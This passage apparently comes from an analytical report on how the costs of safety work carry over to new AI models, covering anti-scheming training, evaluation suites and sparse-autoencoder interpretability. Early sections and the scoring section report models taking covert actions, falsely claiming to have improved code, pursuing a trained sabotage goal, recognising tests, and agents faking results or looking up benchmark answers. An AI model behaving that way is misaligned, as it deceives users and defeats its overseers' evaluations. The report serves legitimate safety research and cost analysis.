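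The improvement was smaller when OpenAI tested the model on prompts representative of real ChatGPT traffic. Training lowered the rate of deception, such as falsely claiming to have improved a user's code, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI cautions that this test used a different method, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, and says it doesn't fully understand why the reduction was smaller.

One possible reason is that the models recognised the artificial tests. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed thoughts about being evaluated from a model's reasoning, and rarer when they inserted such thoughts. Evaluation awareness therefore explains some of the improvement, but probably not most of it, because even after training the models mentioned being evaluated in only about one in twenty samples. However, a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

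In a separate OpenAI run that trained only capabilities, explicit reasoning about being evaluated rose from 2.0% to 20.6%, so training against scheming wasn't the main source of this awareness. Ordinary capabilities training can therefore make the next model more likely to recognize a laboratory's anti-scheming environments as tests, even if the laboratory has never used them.

The researchers also tried the method on a version of o4-mini that they had trained to secretly sabotage a successor model. The training largely suppressed this goal, but they still found situations in which the model acted on it. A capable schemer might resist the training itself, but the researchers gave this model no reason to do so. Hobbhahn calls the study's conditions "easy mode" and expects training to be harder when a model recognises tests before the anti-scheming training begins.

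### What a later model could reuse

The study provides some evidence that the method can be reused, since it lowered covert actions by similar proportions in o3 and o4-mini. However, these models belong to the same generation, and neither had much evaluation awareness before the training. Some parts of the work are more likely than others to be reusable on a more capable successor.

The specification is the easiest to keep because it is short, doesn't depend on a particular model, and applies to situations that the training never covered. A developer might have to add rules as AI systems take on new kinds of work, but writing another page costs very little.

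The training environments are also easy to copy, but they only work on a model that sometimes takes the covert action. A successor that always refuses would score the same on every attempt and learn nothing new. A successor that refuses because it recognises the setup is more worrying, since further training would reinforce its ability to spot tests. The developer would see perfect scores in both cases, so it would need other evidence to decide whether to replace the environments. Hobbhahn says of more realistic test scenarios that realism "has always an expiration date", and the same probably holds for training.

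This problem affects the test environments sooner, because they are used only to measure behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out the same autumn, showed evaluation awareness 54% of the time on Hobbhahn's strictest measure.

The developer has to repeat the training for each new model. It can save time by reusing the old filtered attempts, but it has to collect on-policy examples from the new model. It also has to rerun the reinforcement learning and the final tests.

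Anti-scheming training used little computing in 2025. In one experiment, the researchers followed the anti-scheming training of o4-mini with coding practice that used more than 100 times as much computing, and the coding run was itself only an experiment. Checking the results took more labour. According to Hobbhahn, six people spent several days only reading the models' reasoning, or about 30 working days in total if it took them a week. The longest transcript was about the length of *Macbeth*, and many transcripts contained strange words whose meaning was unclear.

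The same experiment tested how well the safety training lasted. After the coding practice, covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original 8.7%. The share of cases in which the model cited the specification fell from 81.5% to 65.8%, and it treated the rules slightly more as suggestions. This supports the fixed-cost argument, because the effect of a small amount of safety training survived a much larger amount of capability training. However, the experiment covered only one small model and one kind of practice. If the effect keeps weakening in longer runs, a developer will have to repeat the safety training periodically, and its cost will rise with the amount of capability training.

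### Evidence from 2026

Later work suggests that the recognition problem continued after o3. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, examines how often models reason about graders, rewards or monitoring that aren't part of the scenario, including when they never decide whether they are in a test. Such reasoning increased during o3's capability training, even in environments where total reasoning length stayed about the same, and OpenAI saw increases in more recent training runs too.

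OpenAI also compared o3 after part of its capability training with the released version, which had been through the company's standard alignment training. (This was separate from the anti-scheming experiment.) The results differed sharply between environments:

| Environment | Reasoning about grading or oversight, before | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| An impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| A quiz where high scores would block the model's release | 23.5% | 54.5% |
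| A log that the model has an incentive to falsify | 54.9% | 2.7% |

In the log environment, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, but the researchers couldn't yet tell whether the model had become honest for the right reasons or had merely stopped writing about the grader. In the latter case, rerunning the same environments on a later model would make the problem harder to see, and a developer would need new ways to examine the model's motives as well as new scenarios. A July 2026 Apollo Research study of one such method found that production reinforcement learning made models more inclined to seek reward.

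Anthropic's 2026 results are more encouraging. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic built a test for biased reasoning, where a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. Adding more alignment environments to reinforcement learning reduced this behaviour on the test, even though the test was not used in training. As in the study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, training helped in situations it did not cover, so a developer may not need a separate environment for every possible failure.

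Anthropic got that improvement by adding environments, though, and it says it is still expanding its alignment training to keep pace with its models' capabilities. It also says that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, involved in a January 2026 incident, was trained on a significantly different mix of environments from the models in the later incidents. The mix had changed that much within months, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of the old environments it kept.

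## Evaluation suites

Developers train models in RL environments and measure them with evaluation suites. Both consist largely of tasks and graders, and both lose value as models improve. Besides tasks, software and scoring rules, a suite often includes human baselines, which show how well people do on the same tasks or how long they take. These baselines help developers interpret a model's score.

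### Shared software and its upkeep

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gives away its evaluation software, Inspect. With Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, it also created a public repository of tests that run on Inspect. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes the first eight months of maintaining the repository. By the end of that period, it held more than 70 evaluations, including Cybench, which tests hacking skills, and AgentHarm, which tests how well a model's safeguards work.

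Volunteers converted many of these tests from published papers into a form that Inspect can run. They worked in five-week cohorts, with one project manager for every five to ten engineers. If each of the 70 tests had taken one engineer five full weeks, the work would have taken about seven engineer-years and cost about $2 million at $300,000 a year. That is under 0.02% of Anthropic's current annual spending on computing for training, research and internal use. Every laboratory can use the converted tests.

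The repository also needs maintenance. The maintainers run frontier models on part of each test and investigate when the scores differ from the original results by more than 5%. Such differences are fairly common because researchers don't always publish the exact settings they used. When someone updates a test, the maintainers have to repeat the manual checks, which Abbas and colleagues call a substantial overhead.

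New models can also break old software. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) describes a common system for testing AI agents on nine benchmarks. When OpenAI stopped accepting one setting for o3 and o4-mini, several of the system's scaffolds (the programs that supply a model with prompts, tools and a control loop) stopped working. Some companies also changed which model a name referred to without telling users. Still, the common system cut the time needed to set up a benchmark, which could previously take a person a week, to hours.

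METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, built its own evaluation software, Vivaria, in 2023 and replaced it with Inspect for the results it published in January 2026. To check the effect, METR (2026) ran five models on the same tasks in both systems. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria, but the differences were small enough that METR attributes most of the change in its published estimates to new tasks and random variation. So a developer can probably change its software without losing the value of its tasks, but it has to pay for duplicate runs to be sure.

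### How quickly tasks wear out

METR has also published some of the best evidence on how tasks become less useful for evaluation as models improve. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. To estimate this, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't.

METR's original suite, from March 2025, had 170 tasks. Ten months later METR removed 15 of them, changed 53 and added 73, for a total of 228. About 40% of the original tasks needed repair or removal in less than a year, usually because of confusing descriptions, scoring errors or being easy to reward-hack. METR found these faults through use, and they would have needed fixing even if models had stopped improving.

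The 73 added tasks addressed saturation. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so METR needed much longer ones. The revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, this cut the upper end of the confidence interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

That gain lasted for about one model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours. But Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. When METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, only 5 of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, too few to show how far beyond 16 hours the model could go.

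In November 2026, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds far longer tasks than the original suite had, and more open-ended ones. The top of METR's scale thus lasted about ten months the first time and only two or three months the second.

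Changing the tasks also changes the results for older models. The January revision lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised its GPT-5 estimate by 55%. A developer comparing a new model with its predecessor therefore has to run the new tasks on both. METR retested only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer available and others would have needed a different scaffold.

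METR's suite measures general ability at software and research, which matters for safety because it indicates what a model could do unsupervised. AISI tests for a more specific danger with a simulated computer network that takes 32 steps to attack. A model first completed all 32 in April 2026. AISI can still compare how often models finish and how far the others get, but the results no longer show that models are incapable of a full attack.

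For comparison, SWE-bench Verified is an ordinary capability benchmark of 500 real software problems. OpenAI introduced it in August 2024 and dropped it 18 months later, after finding faulty tests and signs that models had seen some of the problems in training. Three cases are too few to estimate an average lifespan, but they give no reason to think that tests for dangerous capabilities last longer than other capability tests, since both become easier as models improve.

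When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the laboratory can use that result as evidence that the model isn't dangerous. Once the model passes, the laboratory loses this evidence and has to build a harder test or treat the model as dangerous. Treating it as dangerous saves the cost of a new test but adds the cost of safeguards.

A test of how a model chooses to behave is still useful after a model gets a perfect score, because that is the result the developer wanted. It goes out of date only when agents get new tools that it doesn't cover, or when models recognise the test.

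### Longer tasks and the people who time them

A human baseline costs roughly in proportion to the length of the task, because METR needs skilled people to work through it. METR assumed a rate of $150 an hour in another project. At that rate, and with three people per task, the costs are:

| Task length | One person, one task | Three people, one task | Three people, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $150 | $450 | $22,500 |
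| 16 hours | $2,400 | $7,200 | $360,000 |
| 160 hours (about a month) | $24,000 | $72,000 | $3.6 million |

This assumes that every tester succeeds. In practice, METR's testers often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's difficulty, and METR left failed attempts out of its time estimates. If half of the attempts took the full time and then failed, the 50 month-long tasks would cost $7.2 million to baseline. Longer tasks also cost more to design because someone has to try each one to find broken tools and unintended shortcuts, and a trial of a month-long task can take weeks.

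METR has mostly avoided this expense by estimating how long people would take, which is much cheaper than timing them. In its January 2026 suite, it measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, compared with 6 of 14 in the original suite. The estimates are least certain for the tasks that matter most for evaluating the newest models. METR also corrected its human times for 26 tasks in the January 2026 revision.

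If developers measured how long humans take on every task, human baselines could be a safety cost that grows faster than training budgets. METR found that AI time horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, which is nearly sevenfold growth a year. If the tasks in a suite lengthened at that rate, *h* in the formula for the safety share would be about 7 for human baselines, while *g* is about 4 for a budget like Anthropic's, so the baselines' share would rise by about 70% a year.

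Developers would run out of time before they ran out of money, though. If task length grew sevenfold each year, a 160-hour task would give way after three years to one that takes a person about 26 years of full-time work. Even a one-year task is impractical to baseline, because models would improve greatly before the person finished. Developers will have to rely on estimates, divide long projects between several people, or find tasks that need no fixed length.

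METR has tried a task of this last kind, The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports. The task comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. A model can always make the training a little faster, so models won't reach a top score for a long time. The volunteers had already documented 82 improvements, which gave METR a human baseline almost for free. METR calculated that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% gain in speed, based on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates.

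METR then gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. METR stresses that the human figure is very uncertain, and few projects have such a well-documented history. The method also moves some of the cost from building the test to running it, since each attempt by a new model can cost another $10,000.

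### Scoring

Scoring rules cost little to copy if a program can check the answer, but they can fail on a new model that behaves in ways the designers didn't expect. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that wrote plausible-looking results directly into their code to pass the tests. Agents also searched the web for the benchmark and found the correct answer in eight cases.

A fault in a test can also make a model look weaker than it is. In three of the benchmarks, agents met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed. This is the worse kind of error for a dangerous-capability test, because the developer might conclude that a model can't do something that it can.

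Kapoor and colleagues found these problems by having language models search the records of agents' actions, then checking a sample by hand. In one case, they had already paid for the runs when they discovered that a scaffold's prompt contained examples from the benchmark, and they had to discard the results. A developer that reuses an old grader should therefore budget for reading some of the new model's transcripts, which is a recurring cost.

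Open-ended tasks add to the work of evaluating each new model. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the results. No program could score them reliably, so each new model takes up expert time. Longer, less structured tasks may stay useful for longer than short ones with fixed answers, but they are more expensive to score.

### What a run costs

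The price of running the same test varies widely between models. Abbas and colleagues estimated the cost of three evaluations at April 2025 prices. They put the hardest level of GAIA, a test of general assistants, at $1,265 with GPT-4.5 and $9.37 with DeepSeek-R1, a 135-fold difference. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures for software and assistant benchmarks, from a public leaderboard that tested three frontier models.

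| Test | Cheapest model | Most expensive model | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | $0.57 | $81 | Abbas and colleagues, April 2025 |
| Cybench (hacking) | $1.57 | $197 | Abbas and colleagues, April 2025 |
| GAIA, level 3 | $9 | $1,265 | Abbas and colleagues, April 2025 |
| SWE-bench Verified | $715 | $935 | Shi and colleagues, June 2026 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | $641 | $2,270 | Shi and colleagues, June 2026 |

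The Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about $40,000 for 21,730 task attempts by nine models, or less than $2 per attempt. The average cost of an evaluation ranged from $13 for the cheapest benchmark to over $450 for the most expensive, Online Mind2Web, in which agents use websites. Kapoor and colleagues didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on that benchmark because they expected the run to cost about $20,000. Costs also varied with the scaffold. On Online Mind2Web, one combination of model and scaffold cost $171 and another $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

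These are small sums for a large laboratory, but they may be growing quickly. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) combined benchmark results with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, but the cost of running the best model of the time rose 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark, because the best models use far more computation per question. If computation becomes ten times cheaper and a better model uses a hundred times as much, the bill rises tenfold.

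The rising figure is the relevant one for safety testing because a developer has to test its newest model. If testing costs tripled each year, their share of Anthropic's compute spending would fall, because that spending grew fourfold. If they grew 18-fold, their share would more than quadruple each year. The range is wide partly because each benchmark had only five to seven record-setting models in the period. Gundlach and colleagues used market prices, which overstate what a laboratory pays to test its own model.

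Developers often have to repeat a test because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Abbas and colleagues use a rule for how many repeats are worthwhile. They choose *K*, the number of runs, so that

(average variance within a question) ÷ *K*

is much smaller than the variance between questions. If the variance is 0.10 within questions and 0.15 between them, a single run leaves a ratio of 67%. Five runs reduce it to 13% and ten to 7%, so the second five add little.

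Ruling out rare misbehaviour takes many more runs. If a model behaves well in *n* independent attempts, its developer can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 clean attempts. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a median cost of $3.26 per task on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. At that price, 3,000 attempts cost about $10,000, and ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 costs about $1 million. Developers may want to rule out such low rates as they give models more power to act alone, so running costs can rise even if the tests and prices stay the same.

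Staff can be a tighter limit than computing for outside testers. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR has about 30 people and gets free computing credits from the major AI companies in exchange for helping test their models. Even so, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may measure new models late or skip some releases because of limited capacity.

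### Cheaper tests and what they miss

One way to save money is to run fewer tasks. Ndzomga keeps only those that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed, because tasks that nearly everyone passes or fails are of little use for comparing agents. On seven benchmarks, this removed 44–70% of the tasks. The shortened tests ranked agents in almost the same order as the full ones, with an average correlation of 0.94 and a worst case of 0.87.

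Predictions of the actual scores were much less reliable. With the best method of choosing tasks, they accounted for 90% of the variation between agents in the easiest comparison but only 54% in the hardest. Ndzomga therefore advises against using shortened tests to make absolute claims about capability. Safety decisions often depend on such claims, for example whether a model can complete a cyberattack at all. The method also drops the hardest tasks, which are the most likely to reveal a new dangerous ability.

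The savings aren't immediate, either, because a developer has to run the full test on five to ten agents before it knows which tasks to keep. A sudden jump in capability can also make that selection useless, so the method suits routine comparisons between versions of one model better than the first test of a new generation.

Shi and colleagues save money within each task by stopping agents early. They train two small classifiers on records of earlier agents, one to predict success and one to predict failure. Both classifiers run after each step, and the software stops the agent as soon as either prediction is confident enough. For example, an agent that keeps retrying the same edit and getting the same error will probably fail. On three benchmarks, this saved 13–26% of steps. The predictions were right 89–97% of the time, and agents' success rates shifted by only one or two percentage points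 on average.

An error of one or two percentage points hardly matters when comparing coding agents, but it is larger than the 0.4% rate of covert actions that OpenAI and Apollo Research measured in o3 after anti-scheming training. Early stopping can also make safety tests miss harmful actions, since an agent might fix the code in step 23 and delete something important in step 40. The classifiers also learn from older agents, so they may be wrong about a model that works differently.

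If a developer cut 63% of tasks (Ndzomga's overall figure) and a quarter of the steps in the rest, its bill would fall to about 28% of the original. This saving happens only once, and at the growth rates Gundlach and colleagues report, costs would return to their old level in about 5 to 14 months.

### Suites that models recognise

Evaluation awareness can spoil tests of dangerous capabilities as well as tests of behaviour, because a model with a reason to hide what it can do might deliberately fail.

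In its draft IPO prospectus, Anthropic calls a model's potential to know it is being tested a "significant limitation" on the company's ability to assess safety, according to The Indian Express, which relies on a Reuters review of the document. Anthropic adds that unexpected capabilities may emerge in training and become apparent only after release. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the disclosure doesn't show how often models recognize tests. It does show that Anthropic considers the problem serious enough to matter to its business, and it is consistent with the 54% rate of evaluation awareness that Hobbhahn reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

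The agents that looked up benchmark answers on the web are a simple example of recognition. They needed no subtle clues, because the tasks were public. Public tests can also get into training data. Abbas and colleagues call this a persistent challenge and note that outsiders have no standard way to run private tests without risking a leak. Sharing a suite makes its software cheaper for everyone, but it can also make its tasks stop being useful sooner. A laboratory can avoid this by using public software with private tasks, though it then has to pay for the tasks itself.

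Evaluation awareness also makes it hard to know when to replace a test. Scores show when a capability test is saturated, but a perfect score on a behaviour test, like one in a training environment, can mean either that the model behaves well or only that it recognised the test. To find out which, the developer has to do extra work, such as making some versions of the test more realistic or comparing the results with the model's behaviour in real use. More realistic tests will cost more because they need working tools, believable files and long histories, but nobody has published figures on how much more.

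### Judgements on software, tasks and runs

| Part | What a new generation requires | Growth in cost | How firm the judgement is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Repairs and compatibility checks, perhaps 5–20% of the original work | Roughly flat | Moderate: METR changed systems with little effect, but the percentage is a guess |
| Capability tasks | Repair or removal of about 40%, plus harder additions | Rises with task length | Moderate: detailed figures, but from one suite |
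| Behaviour tasks | Anything from a few additions to complete replacement | Unknown | Weak: depends on how well models recognise tests |
| Human baselines | New ones for every longer task | Up to sevenfold a year if people time every task | Weak: METR estimates most of the times instead |
| Runs | All of them again | 3- to 18-fold a year for frontier models | Weak: few models, and market prices |

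The fixed-cost argument holds best for evaluation software. It holds less well for evaluation tasks because, although developers can reuse many of them, they have to keep adding harder ones. It does not apply to evaluation runs, which are a recurring expense.

Suppose a laboratory spends $2 million on software, $1 million on 50 long tasks at $20,000 each, and $7.2 million on human baselines for those tasks. Running 100 evaluations on each of ten versions of its model, at $2,000 per evaluation, adds $2 million. The total is roughly $12 million, or about 0.1% of the $11.9 billion a year that Anthropic spends on computing for training, research and internal use.

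If each year the cost of tasks and baselines then grows sevenfold, the cost of runs 18-fold and the budget fourfold, evaluation's share of the budget reaches about 0.5% after two years. If the laboratory estimates human times instead of measuring them and the cost of runs triples each year, the share falls to about 0.04%. Neither figure includes the salaries of the people who choose the tests, read the transcripts and decide whether to believe the results.

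## Interpretability tools

A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test, so developers also look inside the model for signs of what it is doing. Sparse autoencoders are the interpretability tool with the best-documented costs. Each autoencoder fits a single model, so a developer with a new model has to train another, adapt the old one or use a cheaper method.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

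The individual numbers in an activation rarely mean anything, because each helps represent many concepts. But only a few concepts matter at a time. In an example from Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), a model uses the concept of relativity when asked about Einstein, but probably not when writing about omelettes. An autoencoder therefore describes each activation with a few features out of many thousands.

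Training one takes three steps:

1. The developer runs the model on billions of tokens of text and records its activations at one point in one layer.
2. It trains an encoder, which turns each activation into a long list of feature strengths that are nearly all zero, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from that list.
3. It labels the features. A person, or more often another AI model, looks at the passages where a feature is strongest and describes what they have in common.

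Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, the technical paper on the same project, give the equations. For an activation *x*, the feature strengths *f* and the rebuilt activation *x̂* are

*f* = *J*(*Ex* + *b*) and *x̂* = *Df* + *c*.

Training sets the matrices *E* and *D* and the constants *b* and *c*, while *J* changes every entry below a learned threshold to zero. The loss is

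‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in *f*).

The first term measures how inaccurate the copy is, and the second charges a price, λ, for each active feature.

Each feature is a direction in one model's activations, so an autoencoder is specific to that model's weights. An activation in Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters, has 3,584 numbers, and the meaning of a particular combination of them depends on that model's particular training run. A separately trained model arranges the same concepts differently, and if its activations have a different length, the old autoencoder's matrices can't be applied to them at all.

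Feature labels can go out of date even if the model stays the same. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that training an autoencoder twice on the same model and data may produce different concepts. In Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of features matched between two such autoencoders.

### The cost of covering a whole model

Gemma Scope covers every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and three layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. The main release has more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features in total, and there are more than 2,000 autoencoders counting versions trained with different sparsity penalties. Lieberum and colleagues report that the project used over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3. That is more than 700 petaflop/s-days, about twelve times the 60 that OpenAI reported for InstructGPT's PPO-ptx run. Google DeepMind also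 puts it at about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. The project stored about 20 pebibytes of activations.

Most of this cost came from training a complete set of autoencoders rather than just one. Training an autoencoder with 131,000 features took 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 tokens on eight chips. At that speed, training on 8 billion tokens takes about a day. At $2 per chip-hour, this costs roughly $400, not counting the work of collecting activations. A developer that only wants to examine one layer can easily afford a new autoencoder for every model.

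A rough formula shows how the cost of covering every layer compares with pretraining. A typical language model has about 12 × *w*² parameters per layer, where *w* is the length of an activation, and an autoencoder with *F* features has about 2 × *w* × *F*. Under the rule of six operations per parameter and token, the cost of the autoencoders as a share of pretraining is

(*k* × *F* × *T*) ÷ (6 × *w* × *P*),

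where *k* is the number of autoencoders per layer, *T* is the number of tokens used to train each one and *P* is the number used for pretraining. The number of layers cancels out because it raises both costs equally. For Gemma 2 9B, with three autoencoders per layer, 131,000 features, 8 billion tokens and 8 trillion tokens of pretraining, the share is about 1.8%. The actual 15% is higher mainly because Google DeepMind trained several versions of each autoencoder and also covered other models.

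Suppose a laboratory wants the equivalent of Gemma Scope for a model with activation vectors four times as long and five times as much pretraining text. If it keeps the same number of features and trains the autoencoders on the same number of tokens, their cost falls from 15% of the model's training cost to 0.75%, or $7.5 million for a $1 billion training run. If it uses four times as many features and five times as many autoencoder training tokens, the share stays at 15%, or $150 million. Larger models probably need more features. Google DeepMind thinks a language model may be able to detect millions or even billions of features, while its largest autoencoders had about one million. The cost of finding all of a model's features may therefore grow in proportion to the training budget, even though finding a fixed number takes a smaller share of it.

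The successor, for Gemma 3, illustrates what a laboratory reuses in the next generation. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues' *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that the team adapted its old codebase and tutorial and largely kept its training method, but trained new autoencoders for every layer of five models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports about 110 petabytes of stored data, roughly five times as much as before, and over 1 trillion trained parameters, up from hundreds of billions.

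Some of the new tools follow features across several layers. Their parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers, although optimised code keeps the growth in compute roughly linear. McDougall and colleagues trained versions that span all layers only for the two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

There is much less information about frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic had both trained autoencoders on their proprietary models by 2024, but Lieberum and colleagues describe that work as focused on a single layer. Neither company seems to have published the cost of this work.

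### Moving autoencoders within a model family

A chat model starts from the weights of a base model, so the two may be able to share autoencoders. To test this, Lieberum and colleagues generated 1,024 responses with the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They replaced the chat model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Autoencoders trained on the base model did almost as well as those trained on the chat model.

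The base autoencoders' reconstructions were less accurate, though. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features, and adds some chat-specific ones that have little effect on next-word prediction. The new features could matter most for safety work, since post-training is also when a model learns to refuse requests or exploit graders.

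Earlier tests on Mistral-7B show the same pattern. The base model's autoencoder preserved 98.9% of the chat model's predictive performance, compared with 99.0% for the chat model's own autoencoder. But it captured only 61% of the variation in the activations, compared with 69%. Both figures exclude a small number of extreme activations that the base model's autoencoder couldn't handle. Further training on 5 million tokens fixed most of that problem, whereas training from scratch had taken 800 million. The same transfer failed on the first-generation Gemma 2B, where fine-tuning had changed the weights by an unusually large amount.

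McDougall and colleagues made this standard practice in Gemma Scope 2 by fine-tuning the base autoencoders for each chat model. The saving could shrink if the long reinforcement learning runs of 2026 change a model more than ordinary chat training does. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), a study of models trained on their own output, proposes a way to check. Researchers first apply the old autoencoder unchanged, then fine-tune it. If fine-tuning restores its performance, the autoencoder was merely out of date, but if a gap remains, the model's representations have changed in a way that adapting the autoencoder can't fix.

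Transferring autoencoders between model sizes saves less. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) learned linear maps between the activations of a smaller and a larger model trained on the same data. An autoencoder moved this way from Gemma 2 2B to 9B left 21–42% of the variation unexplained. Transferred autoencoders were more useful as a starting point for further training, which took 30–50% less computing than training from scratch in a pair of Pythia models with 70 and 160 million parameters. If this result holds at much greater scale, a developer that trained its autoencoders on a small model first could save up to half the computing needed to train them on the large one.

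An autoencoder may not even work on earlier versions of the same model. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) fitted one to the weights that turn Pythia-160M's final activations into words. The autoencoder worked at the end of pretraining but failed on early snapshots. Developers that test a model several times during training may therefore need more than one autoencoder.

### Separately trained models

Most new model generations involve new pretraining, so transfer between separately trained models matters more for long-run costs. One approach is the crosscoder, a single dictionary, or set of features, trained on two models at once. It joins the two models' activations for the same text into one long input and reconstructs both from the same features. Researchers use crosscoders to find out what fine-tuning changed (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025, *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders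 to Interpret Chat-Tuning*).

The method also works on models from different companies. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) trained a crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. But a crosscoder's set of models is fixed, so adding a third requires retraining. It also needs activations from all of them, so it is a poor substitute for an ordinary autoencoder when a developer wants to study only the newest model.

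In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) designed a dictionary that can accept new models. They trained it on four base models of about 1 billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given feature, such as number 500, is meant to represent the same concept in all four. The shared dictionary captured 80.3% of the variation in activations on average, compared with 83.1% for separate autoencoders and 57.4% for a crosscoder. Ognev and colleagues then froze the list of features and attached models that had not been used in training.

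| Model added later | Relation to the original four | Variation captured, relative to its own autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Chat version of one of them | 100.6% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Next generation of one of them, with a different architecture | 97.2% |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | From another company | 101.0% |

Of the published tests, the one on Qwen3.5 is closest to what a frontier developer would need, and its result is encouraging. But the method's computing savings are limited, because the developer still has to train an encoder and a decoder for the new model, which together are as large as a new autoencoder, and run the old models on the same text to guide the training. The developer can keep the feature labels and any analysis that refers to them.

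Only about 11% of the automatically written feature descriptions passed a strict test of clarity, though separate autoencoders did no better, at 4–10%. Clear descriptions mostly carried over to the other models, but the features' effects on output carried over less well, with a correlation of about 0.5 between models. A feature labelled "deception" might therefore respond to similar text in the new model but affect its output differently. Ognev and colleagues tested only small models, mostly on English text. Using a layer nearer the middle of the models changed how accurately one model's features rebuilt another's activations, so the results may depend on which layer a developer chooses.

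In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) trained a shared space on four models and then attached a fifth, OLMo-2-7B, with only two linear maps, one into the space and one out of it. The maps have about 25 million parameters, a tenth as many as a new autoencoder of the size they used (32,768 features). About 10,000 matched pieces of text were enough to align the maps, whereas autoencoders usually need billions of tokens. OLMo then activated much the same features as the original models on the same text.

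OLMo's activations have 4,096 numbers, while the shared space has only 3,072. Translating them into the space and back preserved about 73% of the variation, compared with 97–98% for models that fit. A frontier laboratory's next model will often have longer activations than its predecessor, so it may have the same problem unless the laboratory builds a much larger space in advance. Kim and colleagues also used a simple matching test to exclude incompatible models before they began, and every candidate scored either at least 90% or at most 5%. A developer can run this test cheaply, but has to build new tools if its new model fails.

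Results from image models are a further reason for caution. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that a frozen shared dictionary explained only about half of the variation in CLIP, a model it had not been trained on. Adding a part trained specifically for CLIP raised this to 83%.

In all of these experiments, it is also hard to tell whether a transferred tool is good enough. McDougall and colleagues say there is no consensus on how to measure an autoencoder's quality. A transferred autoencoder that captures 97% as much variation as a new one could still miss the feature a safety team is looking for.

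### Linear probes

A developer that knows what it is looking for may not need a full dictionary of features. A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to estimate whether, for example, the model is refusing a request. For Gemma 2 9B, a probe has 3,585 parameters, while an autoencoder with 131,000 features has about 940 million.

Kim and colleagues fitted probes for nine subjects and behaviours, including refusal, toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each probe used 100 positive and 100 negative examples per model. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a positive example above a negative one, where guessing gives 0.5. Probes fitted to each model separately averaged 0.963. A single set of probes in the shared space averaged 0.966 on the original models and 0.959 on OLMo, without refitting. The one weak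 result was the probe for bias, which scored 0.853 on OLMo, compared with at least 0.956 on the others.

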